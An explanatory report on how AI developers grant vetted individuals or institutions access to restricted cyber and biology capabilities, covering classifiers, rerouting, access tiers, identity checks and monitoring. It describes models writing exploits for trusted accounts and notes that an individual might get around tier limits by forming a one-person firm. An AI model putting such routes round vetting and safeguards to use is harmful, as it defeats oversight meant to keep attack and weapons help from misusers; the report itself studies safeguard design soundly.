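# Granting Restricted AI Capabilities to Vetted Individuals or to Accountable Institutions

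## Restricted AI capabilities and the choice of whom to vet

A restricted AI capability is something an AI model can do but its developer blocks for ordinary users because it could cause serious harm. The main examples come from computer security and biology. Much of the work in both fields is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm, so blocking it for everyone would also take it away from the people who defend networks and develop vaccines. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have instead set up trusted-access programs, which loosen a model's safeguards for users who have passed checks. For each program, the developer has to decide whether to check the individual user, the organization that person works for, or both.

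### What developers block, and how they unblock it

A company that has fixed a publicly known software flaw may want a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, to confirm that the fix holds. A criminal wants the same code to use against companies that have not installed the fix. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how one model handled such a request. For an ordinary account, either the system flagged the chat or the model declined and offered milder help, such as a scanner that looks for the vulnerable version. For an account in the trusted-access program, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When a second prompt asked for a test of the exploit against a live web address, the model refused the trusted account too. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI had trained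 to be more permissive, complied and broke into a test service.

In biology the overlap can be even closer. The clearest example in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) is live vaccines, because scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Someone planning a weapon can describe the work as vaccine research, and Anthropic's assessments indicated that its Claude Fable 5 model could give such a person significant help that was not available elsewhere.

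Developers enforce these limits in layers. They train the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of stealing credentials. They also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for blocked subjects. When a classifier flags a request or answer, the user may see a warning or a refusal, or the system may pass the request to a weaker model, which still answers but is less useful to an attacker. Anthropic chose the last option when it released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that flagged cyber, biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

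Where a developer sets a classifier's boundary depends on which errors it would rather make. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic, though it knew the block would turn away many harmless questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, and biology-related rerouting fell by about 85% in its own tests. This helped people asking about symptoms or lab results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists still could not use the model for their research.

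Better classifiers can probably keep reducing the number of harmless questions that are flagged by mistake. They can do much less for the vaccine researcher, whose request is one an attacker might also send. OpenAI gives a similar example from cybersecurity, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a patch or a break-in. When a legitimate user and an attacker would use the same words, the developer has to look at who sent them.

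A developer that has decided to trust an account can relax the restriction in two ways. It can keep the same model and change the safeguards around it, or it can train a second model to refuse less. Anthropic takes the first approach with Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, with stricter safeguards on Fable. OpenAI does both. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on a set of requests it assembled for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% for accounts in the lower trusted tier, where the outer filters are off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specially trained version, completed 95.0%. The test covers only the most sensitive requests, so the 2.0% is a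 poor guide to how much the lower tier helps with everyday defensive work. Still, two accounts with "trusted access" can differ enormously in what they can get a model to do, and it would be odd to put them through the same checks.

### Five questions about the unit of vetting

The unit of vetting is the person or body that a program checks, approves and can cut off. For someone working alone, that is one and the same person throughout. For a company the parts come apart, and it helps to ask about them separately:

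1. Who applies?
2. Whose record does the developer check?
3. Who holds the credential, meaning the login, key or seat that opens the capability?
4. Who can lose access?
5. Who pays if the use causes harm?

When a company applies to OpenAI's cyber program, now called Daybreak, any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it, according to OpenAI's help page for the program. The remaining details come from OpenAI's contract terms as of August 2026, which use the program's earlier name. The company describes itself and its intended work, and the individual who submits the form shows a government ID. The approved credentials include the company's account, its API keys (codes that let software call the model) and the user IDs of particular employees. If OpenAI suspects abuse, it can suspend the company, and colleagues who did nothing wrong then lose the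 capability too. If someone uses the approved credentials in breach of the terms, the company has to cover what third parties are owed, without the usual cap on its liability.

An administrator applies, and OpenAI checks the company and one of its employees. The credentials belong partly to each, but the company pays the bill and is the one suspended. It is hard to say whether this program vets individuals or institutions. Only one employee has to show an ID, and the people who use the model may all be colleagues who never have to.

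Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires a company that wants access for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) to attest that it carries out background checks. The employer therefore looks into the individual's past, and Anthropic receives an assurance that this was done.

Three broad models recur in debates about such programs. Individual clearance approves a named person after a background check, as governments do before sharing secrets. Organizational licensing approves a legal entity, which then decides which of its people may use the capability; export licences work roughly like this. A hybrid model requires both the organization and each user within it to qualify, as US rules on the most dangerous pathogens do. OpenAI's route for companies is closer to licensing than to a hybrid, because it requires an ID check for whoever submits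 the form, not for every user.

### What vetting leaves open

Vetting settles whether a person or organization should have access at all. Two other checks often get mixed up with it.

Authentication confirms that the person logging in is the approved user. It is separate from vetting, which individuals joining OpenAI's cyber program undergo through a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that since September 1, 2026, these individuals have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Members without one drop back to the standard level of access. A passkey helps protect an approved account from a thief, which the earlier ID check cannot do, but it does not show whether the account's owner is trustworthy.

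Authorization means that a user is allowed to test a particular system. That permission has to come from the system's owner, not from OpenAI. OpenAI limits Daybreak users to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, but checking this is harder than checking an ID. The wording of a request to try an exploit on a live web address does not show whether the site's owner has agreed. Anthropic asks a company's in-house testers to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is in effect a single promise about tests that nobody has planned yet. In a statement quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI ties wider access to confidence about the user, the target and the permission, but vetting at entry gives direct evidence only about the user.

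A clean record at entry does not guarantee good conduct afterwards either. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for biology models, borrows its design from banks, which verify a client's identity through "know your customer" (KYC) checks before providing any service and then monitor for suspicious patterns. It argues that neither works well alone, because identity checks miss misuse that develops gradually, and monitoring cannot connect misuse to anyone without verified identities. This is one reason why developers want to keep the prompts and answers of the users they trust most. Anthropic stores them for 30 days by default on its Mythos models. The application form in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that even these measures will probably not stop all misuse.

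### From differential access to the programs of 2026

These programs are based on an idea developed in 2025 called differential access, in which a developer shapes who gets an AI system's advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous by default to all but a few chosen defenders. Those few would get access because attackers might steal a model, build their own, or wait for a freely downloadable one to catch up, and a blanket ban would then put defenders at a disadvantage.

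Candidates' places in the queue depended on how safely they could handle the capability and how much others relied on them. This test favours neither individuals nor institutions. The candidates ranged from operators of critical infrastructure to independent "white-hat" hackers, who look for flaws so that they can be fixed. OpenAI's practice at the time was no clearer about whether to vet individuals or organizations. In April 2025 it introduced an ID-based check for users of its API, and an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check verified organizations, not individual users.

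OpenAI began its pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, on February 5, 2026. On April 7 Anthropic opened its unreleased Claude Mythos model to selected companies, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). A week later OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a vetted group. By August many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI divided its program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and the more permissive Daybreak Red. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cyber capability, and limited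 its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic moved to three cyber tiers in October, and in November it offered Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

OpenAI and Anthropic began with different approaches. OpenAI built its pilot around automated identity checks on individuals and offered more permissive models to a limited set of partner organizations. It said in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic chose which companies would get its strongest model. The two now have much the same arrangement for cyber work, in which individuals can apply for the lowest trusted tier and the higher tiers are for organizations.

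### Four applicants

Four invented applicants show how much depends on the unit a program chooses.

A bug hunter works alone, looking for flaws in companies' software and reporting them for rewards. For this applicant, all five questions have the same answer. A passport shows who the bug hunter is, and a list of past finds shows some skill. But no employer backs the application, and one person could hardly pay for the damage from a serious attack.

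A large company might employ a red team of 60 people to attack its own systems before someone else does. The company is easy to check because it has a registration number, an annual report and probably one or two security certificates. The AI developer learns about the 60 people mostly from their employer. As people leave and join the team, organizational licensing also allows each new member to get access without any outside check.

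Another case is a small security-testing firm that hires freelancers when it has more work than its staff can handle. OpenAI's August terms allowed a customer to give access only to its "own personnel", and it is unclear whether a freelancer on a three-week contract counts. The same freelancer may work for a competitor the next month. The firm's clients own the systems being tested, so each job also needs the client's permission. A firm this size may have little more money to pay for harm than the bug hunter has.

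The last applicant is a postdoctoral virologist at a university who wants a model's help with vaccine research. Classifiers block virology, among other subjects, so the virologist needs trusted access for ordinary work. OpenAI's biology terms cover only ["institutionally authorized"](#) research, so a strong publication record will not be enough to get that access from OpenAI.

The wording comes from the contract in which OpenAI sets out approved uses. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* likewise describes access for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. The university therefore has to act before the virologist can get access. Postdocs also tend to move every few years. Under organizational licensing, the virologist's access would stay with the old university. An individual clearance could move to the new one, but the virologist would no longer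 have the biosafety committee and supervisor who had overseen the work.

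## Cyber access: what individuals and organizations can obtain

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, individuals can apply only for the lowest tier of trusted cyber access. Anthropic's first program for its strongest cyber model excluded individuals. OpenAI at first admitted them to its upper tier too, but later stopped taking their applications.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had concluded that AI could now outperform all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave access to organizations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*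 (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organizations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Individual researchers could not join, but maintainers of open-source software could request access through a separate program.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Almost no individual could meet a standard based on how many people depend on an applicant's software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that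 NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

The original group of about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the flaws had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

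These are counts of flaws found, and Anthropic had already written in June that the bottleneck was checking, disclosing and patching them. The counts make a good case for giving strong models to organizations with a lot of important code, but they aren't evidence against giving the models to individuals, because individuals were hardly represented.

Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which offered a single level of access and covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In a September approval e-mail, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic said it would no longer block "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty" work by default. The approval covered one "organization", by which Anthropic meant one customer account, so a company with several accounts had to apply for each.

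Anthropic also spread some of the benefit without vetting every recipient. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users have direct access to a model and can try to steer it. Someone who only receives a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. In August the company therefore began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's code and returns findings with suggested fixes, but does not let the customer ask the model for an exploit.

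### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older program into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The table reflects Anthropic's help page as of early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
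| Approved users | No default limit for organizations; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers give access to the same models: Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the models' cyber safeguards. An approved bug hunter on a personal plan can therefore use the same Mythos model as a team that tests power grids, though for a narrower range of work. Some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, remain off limits for everyone. The biology safeguards also stay in place.

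**Defense Access.** An individual has to show a physical government ID, such as a passport, describe the security work and accept the program's terms, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's checklist for individuals includes no certificate, reference or background check. But Claims Journal describes the eligible researchers as people with a record of reported vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reminds applicants to make their bug-bounty profiles public, so reviewers probably look at past finds.

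An organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number, along with identity details for the person who applies. It also has to attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login method will have to resist phishing, so that a fake website cannot capture a code and reuse it, and static or long-lived API keys will no longer work. Anyone who copies a key can use it, so ending long-lived keys removes one way for an outsider to use an approved account.

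How precisely an organization can choose who gets Defense Access depends on the product it buys. Administrators on an Enterprise plan assign access by role, and those using the API assign it by workspace. On the smaller Team plan, everyone in the account gets access, including people who do no security work.

**Red Team Access** requires the company to prove more about itself, including about the people on its team. An in-house red team must document its employer's security program, for example with the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, an outside auditor's certificate or a paid bug-bounty program at least a year old. It must also name its lead, give its approximate size and show its skill through members' professional certifications, public research or a redacted report of an internal test. A government red team provides much the same evidence but doesn't have to document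 a security program.

The list for a specialist testing firm is shorter. A single item in the firm's own name can be enough, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software flaws. A smaller firm that has nothing of the kind needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
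- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Matching one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval.

The organization also attests to controls over its staff and equipment, including background checks, phishing-resistant logins, accounts on its own e-mail domain, devices it controls, and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic's instructions about API keys are inconsistent. The applicant checklist requires Red Team organizations to replace the keys every seven days, while the setup guide instructs API customers to turn them off.

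Within the limit of 75, the administrator can add people without a new application, as long as they belong to the team named in the original one. API customers have to count every administrator of their account as a user, even those who do no testing. The 60-person red team from the earlier example would fit if the company had no more than 15 administrators outside the team. If the total exceeded 75, every workspace would lose its trusted access until the count came back down. This form of organizational licensing is much tighter than approving a company as a whole, although the employer still chooses who gets access.

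A company that relies on outside testers cannot lend them its seats, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to submit its own application. A freelancer who joins a small security company for three weeks has no firm to apply through, and as an individual could get only Defense Access.

**Specialized Access**, the top tier, is for teams authorized to attack systems such as flight software, power grids and the networks that move money between banks. They must list the activities that Red Team Access does not let them carry out. They need the Red Team controls plus single sign-on (one centrally managed login for all of a company's services) and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic reviews each organization in depth with the US government. Running critical infrastructure does not itself qualify an applicant, and Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators. Applicants for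 a higher tier who already meet a lower tier's requirements get the lower tier while they wait.

Glasswing members also move into this tier, the most permissive one, and [need no new approval](#) for current models. They were admitted to Glasswing because so many people depend on their software, whereas newcomers to the tier have to show that they carry out high-risk tests.

Anthropic can also refuse an organization after verifying its identity and work. The October version of Anthropic's help page mentions an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to provide access. Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because those customers might use the capability for other purposes.

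### Client work and stored prompts

By default, approval covers only internal use, which means security work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug-bounty research also counts as internal, even though nearly all of it is on other companies' software, provided the researcher is not doing it for a client.

A penetration-testing firm, by contrast, needs a second approval before it can use its access for customers. Anthropic offers this approval for what it calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model, review its work and hand over a finished product such as a report. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Each service needs its own application, which must name a security contact and the company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. In October it accepted applications only for managed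 services. It now also accepts them for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but still not for products in which customers write their own prompts. Anthropic can remove a firm from the program for serving customers without approval.

Anthropic's program requires participants to accept data retention, except for organizations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Those organizations can use the program internally with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic does not keep their prompts and outputs. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that runs automated monitoring on data held in cloud storage the customer controls, according to its page for Mythos 5.2.

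By default, people review the automated safety flags, and Anthropic does not offer the program to most customers on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service because Bedrock does not yet support that review. Yet Anthropic may have less to examine from an exempt company with dozens of approved users than from a single bug hunter. The company has passed more checks, but it also has more people who could misuse the access.

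### OpenAI's route for individuals

Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two tiers, must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the program. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security and register a physical security key before starting the identity check.

According to OpenAI's description of Advanced Account Security, the user can no longer sign in with a password or recover the account by e-mail, and login sessions are shorter. The security key must store its credential so that it can't be copied to another device, and OpenAI checks signed information from the key about its model. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI's troubleshooting page gives existing members a deadline of October 1, a month later than the date first announced.

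The applicant then completes an identity check through Persona, an identity-verification company. Biometric Update reports that the check combines a government ID with know-your-customer checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. These checks help establish that a real, identifiable person owns the account, but they provide much less information about that person's competence or intentions. A member who later switches off the security settings can lose access and must repeat the identity check to regain it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access after a technical error in its verification process, and one user reports in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that a second check then found them ineligible.

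Individuals could once get more access from OpenAI by providing more evidence about themselves. When OpenAI expanded the program in April, it added tiers for customers willing to authenticate themselves further as legitimate defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Today individuals are not eligible to apply for Daybreak Red, however much evidence they provide.

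### OpenAI's route for organizations

A company applies from within OpenAI's products, and one approval covers both ChatGPT and the API. Access is off by default. An owner of the company's account turns it on for particular groups of employees or API projects, and in many cases the user must also select it for the request. Administrators now have much finer control than in June, when OpenAI was still asking companies to reserve a whole account or workspace for internal security work. Government bodies apply through a separate form, and the form for organizations asks whether the applicant is a government entity or directly supports a government's work.

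The models available in each tier, from OpenAI's help page as of late November, are as follows:

| Models | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
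| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

The exception in the second row is for Blue users whose organization has approval for Red. They can get fewer refusals on those three models than Blue users who joined as individuals, so two people in the same tier can get different behavior from the same model because of who employs them.

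Daybreak Red organizations must use single sign-on and enforce multi-factor authentication, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in a software directory. To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organization also needs OpenAI's approval for that specific model and must send API requests from pre-approved internet addresses. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which OpenAI handles separately. A project with zero data retention must set up a feature called Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

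Daybreak customers may not resell access, route outsiders' requests through their accounts, or build the capability into a product for others. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve external users to a separate partner program. Its rules allow customers to work on someone else's systems with explicit permission, so a testing firm can apparently examine a client's network as long as the client never gets to use the model. Anthropic's managed-service approval sets nearly the same limits, except that Anthropic reviews each service first.

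### Why either company admits individuals

Both developers base their arguments on the number of defenders they want to reach. In August OpenAI called "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders" crucial, despite the added risk from models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic predicted in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also noted that volunteers often maintain widely used open-source software. An access program open only to companies would exclude some of the people best placed to fix the code those companies run.

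OpenAI is also reluctant, on principle, to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. That principle is in tension with Daybreak, because one factor OpenAI weighs is an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is a judgment about whose defense matters. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as the strategy leading labs were converging on and argued that the two companies' programs were becoming a new center of power in the industry.

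Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access "at this time", and OpenAI describes Red as "currently" for organizations, so neither presents the limit as permanent. Reaching more defenders is not a reason to keep individuals at the first tier. The reason may be practical, since company e-mail domains, managed devices and background checks all depend on an employer to impose them. A hardware key serves a similar purpose to the login rules, but an individual has nobody to carry out the other controls. A developer could arrange its own background checks on individuals, but this would cost money and take time.

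### What individuals lose as models grow stronger

OpenAI's rules have tightened as its models have improved. When it launched the Blue and Red tiers on August 10, both were open to approved individuals as well as organizations. GPT-6 Astra, which has a "critical" cyber rating, followed in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, though OpenAI says some may have access as an exception.

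OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concerns that attackers could use it to greatly strengthen cyberattacks. The sequence fits the idea that OpenAI excluded individuals from the upper tier because its models had become more capable, but the company has not given that as its reason for changing the rule.

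OpenAI's August tests give some idea of how the tiers differed in practice. One prompt requested a tool to get past a Mac's password prompts and decrypt the browser's stored cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused a Blue user, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied for a Red user. On OpenAI's wider set of advanced attack requests, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 57.3%, far above Sol with Blue access but well below GPT-5.6-Cyber.

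The lower tier was much less of a handicap for finding flaws. Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber in a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, partly because the specialized model sometimes wrote shorter reports. Sol also did best on a hard exploitation benchmark when each model had the standard 300 turns. A bug hunter with Blue access in August therefore had a very strong tool for finding flaws and writing reports, and mainly lacked help with the most aggressive techniques.

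Individuals' access has since worsened relative to organizations'. The most recent OpenAI models with reduced refusals for individual Blue users are GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while Red organizations get the same reduction on GPT-6.2. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, which would close part of the gap.

Anthropic now gives individuals access to stronger models but limits the type of work they can do with them. Individuals could not join Glasswing in April, but since October they have been able to use Mythos through Defense Access. The old single access level covered basic penetration testing, but the new program lists authorized penetration testing under Red Team Access, which individuals cannot apply for. Existing members keep their old terms for the models they were already using.

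The bug hunter will struggle most with the boundary between "validating" a flaw, which Defense Access covers, and "developing an exploit", which falls under Red Team Access. A convincing bug report often includes code proving the flaw is real, and that code may be a working exploit.

An individual might get around the limit by forming a company. A one-person firm would not have the two certified testers that Anthropic expects from small firms without other proof, but a recent CVE credit in the firm's name would meet the evidence requirement for testing firms. The owner, as the only employee, would then have to attest to their own background check.

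## Biology access: why programs rely on institutions

OpenAI offers four routes to its restricted biology capabilities, all for organizations or research teams. Anthropic offers one, for organizations. An individual bug hunter can get some trusted cyber access from either company, but neither advertises an equivalent for individual biologists.

### OpenAI's routes

OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for institutions that already have a service agreement, which must request an application from their account representative. OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety and security controls as well as its proposed work. An approved institution gets more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some scientists doing beneficial research.

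Trusted Access for Biology Research has a public application form and covers OpenAI's mainline models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the person submitting the form to have a verifiable identity, an affiliation with the institution and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development and laboratory support, as well as bioinformatics, data analysis and supervised teaching, which may not need a laboratory.

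Much of the contract concerns how the organization manages its people. The attestations cover channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate", and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. The customer has to notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. Like cyber customers, it also has to cover what third parties are owed after a breach of the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this.

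GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life-science research, has its own application. OpenAI's *Request access* lists three conditions for the institution: research with a clear public benefit, strong governance, and tight control over access. To control access, the institution must limit the model to people with "a defined, approved need" and remove their access promptly when the need ends. The person who submits the form also goes through a government ID check. As in the cyber program, OpenAI checks one person's ID and learns about the other users mainly from their employer.

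The fourth route, Rosalind Biodefense, is for developers of defensive tools such as outbreak models and early-warning systems. OpenAI sponsors their access to GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch what they build. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous designs, among the first participants. OpenAI has extended access to selected US government and allied partners and is working with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine coalition CEPI. Applicants can come from any country and may be academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated or commercial. OpenAI also invites "other qualified research teams", which might include groups without a conventional institution behind them.

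OpenAI says the information it collects for Trusted Access for Biology Research helps it tell credible, well-governed users from "actors without a legitimate scientific need". Good governance and scientific need are separate qualities. A well-governed company may have no need for help with virology, while a scientist who needs it may work independently or somewhere with weak governance.

### Anthropic's route

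By August 2026 Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a program it was setting up with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The program began as invitation-only and served selected US organizations, R&D World reported.

Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic says the model is available to "vetted organizations", so a researcher can apparently start an application but needs an organization to complete it. Anthropic publishes tiers, user limits and lists of evidence for its cyber program, but its page for the model gives none of these for biology. The page also mentions no data retention exemption for life scientists, though some cyber customers have one.

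Anthropic's test results suggest that the program matters mainly to researchers in the few fields Anthropic blocks. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A gap this small suggests that the safeguards rarely interfere with scientific work as a whole, though they heavily affect work in the blocked fields.

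In a separate subscription plan for research labs, Anthropic verifies a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a lab, at an academic or nonprofit institution, who can then add the lab's other researchers. The plan did not unlock the blocked biology capabilities, but it shows that a developer can grant access to a group smaller than a university and larger than one person. Unlike a university's legal office, the head of a lab probably knows what each member is working on.

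### Vouching by the home institution

*Know Your Scientist* makes the fullest case for going through institutions, focusing on AI tools that design proteins and genomes. Software can compare a new design with known pathogens, but a truly new design may resemble none of them, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it will be harmful. The paper argues that a developer that cannot judge the output should ask whether it trusts the user.

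A researcher would apply through their home institution, which would confirm their identity and role, assess the proposed use and vouch for both. The developer would keep a list of trusted institutions and could require more of them for riskier models. It might require little for a small protein model, but limit a model that designs whole genomes to institutions with a proven ability to oversee such work. Evidence of that ability includes having a biosafety committee, which reviews experiments that could endanger people or the environment, and receiving federal research funding that comes with oversight rules. The developer would also refuse anyone on government sanctions lists or convicted under biological-weapons laws.

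People without an affiliation could still get access if an institution sponsored them. The sponsor would submit the request, vet the person and the project, and oversee the work, and any misuse would damage its standing with developers. *Know Your Scientist* treats a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That inference seems hasty, since a university could easily refuse because it gains nothing from supervising a stranger.

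Two kinds of monitoring supplement the vouching. The first screens the model's outputs. If a researcher who declared an influenza vaccine project generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, the system flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the project, and the work continues. The same sequences from someone who declared a study of mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer review. The second tracks each user over time for a build-up of flagged outputs or activity that does not match the stated research. A person must review the case before the developer suspends anyone.

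The output screening uses the same comparison with known pathogens that *Know Your Scientist* considers inadequate. The proposal defends this on the grounds that a flag only has to prompt a question, not settle whether a design is dangerous. This works for designs that resemble known pathogens, but a harmful design that doesn't would raise no flag. The developer would then rely on the institution's original judgment and on patterns in the user's behavior.

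The main penalty is loss of access for the user and, after repeated failures, for the whole institution. Developers would share lists of people they had banned, so that those people could not simply move to another developer. Each developer would decide how to handle appeals and how long reviews take. *Know Your Scientist* also concedes that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, that careful insiders would be hard to detect, and that none of these measures work for models people can download and run themselves. It is an untested proposal, so there is no trial evidence of how well universities would vet the people they vouch for.

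### Checks borrowed from DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem for years. A few of the sequences that customers order could help someone build a pathogen or toxin, so the companies screen both the order and the buyer. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how the checks become stricter for more dangerous sequences.

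When a customer orders a harmless DNA sequence, good practice is for the provider to check that the customer has an institutional affiliation. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the provider looks more closely at the customer's identity, scientific background and plans for the DNA. It often also requests a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer and documents showing that the institution is legitimate.

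Unaffiliated buyers are at a disadvantage because even harmless orders involve a check for an institution, and they have no biosafety officer to sign for a risky one. They may have to order through an institution willing to place the order for them, much like the sponsored outsiders in *Know Your Scientist*.

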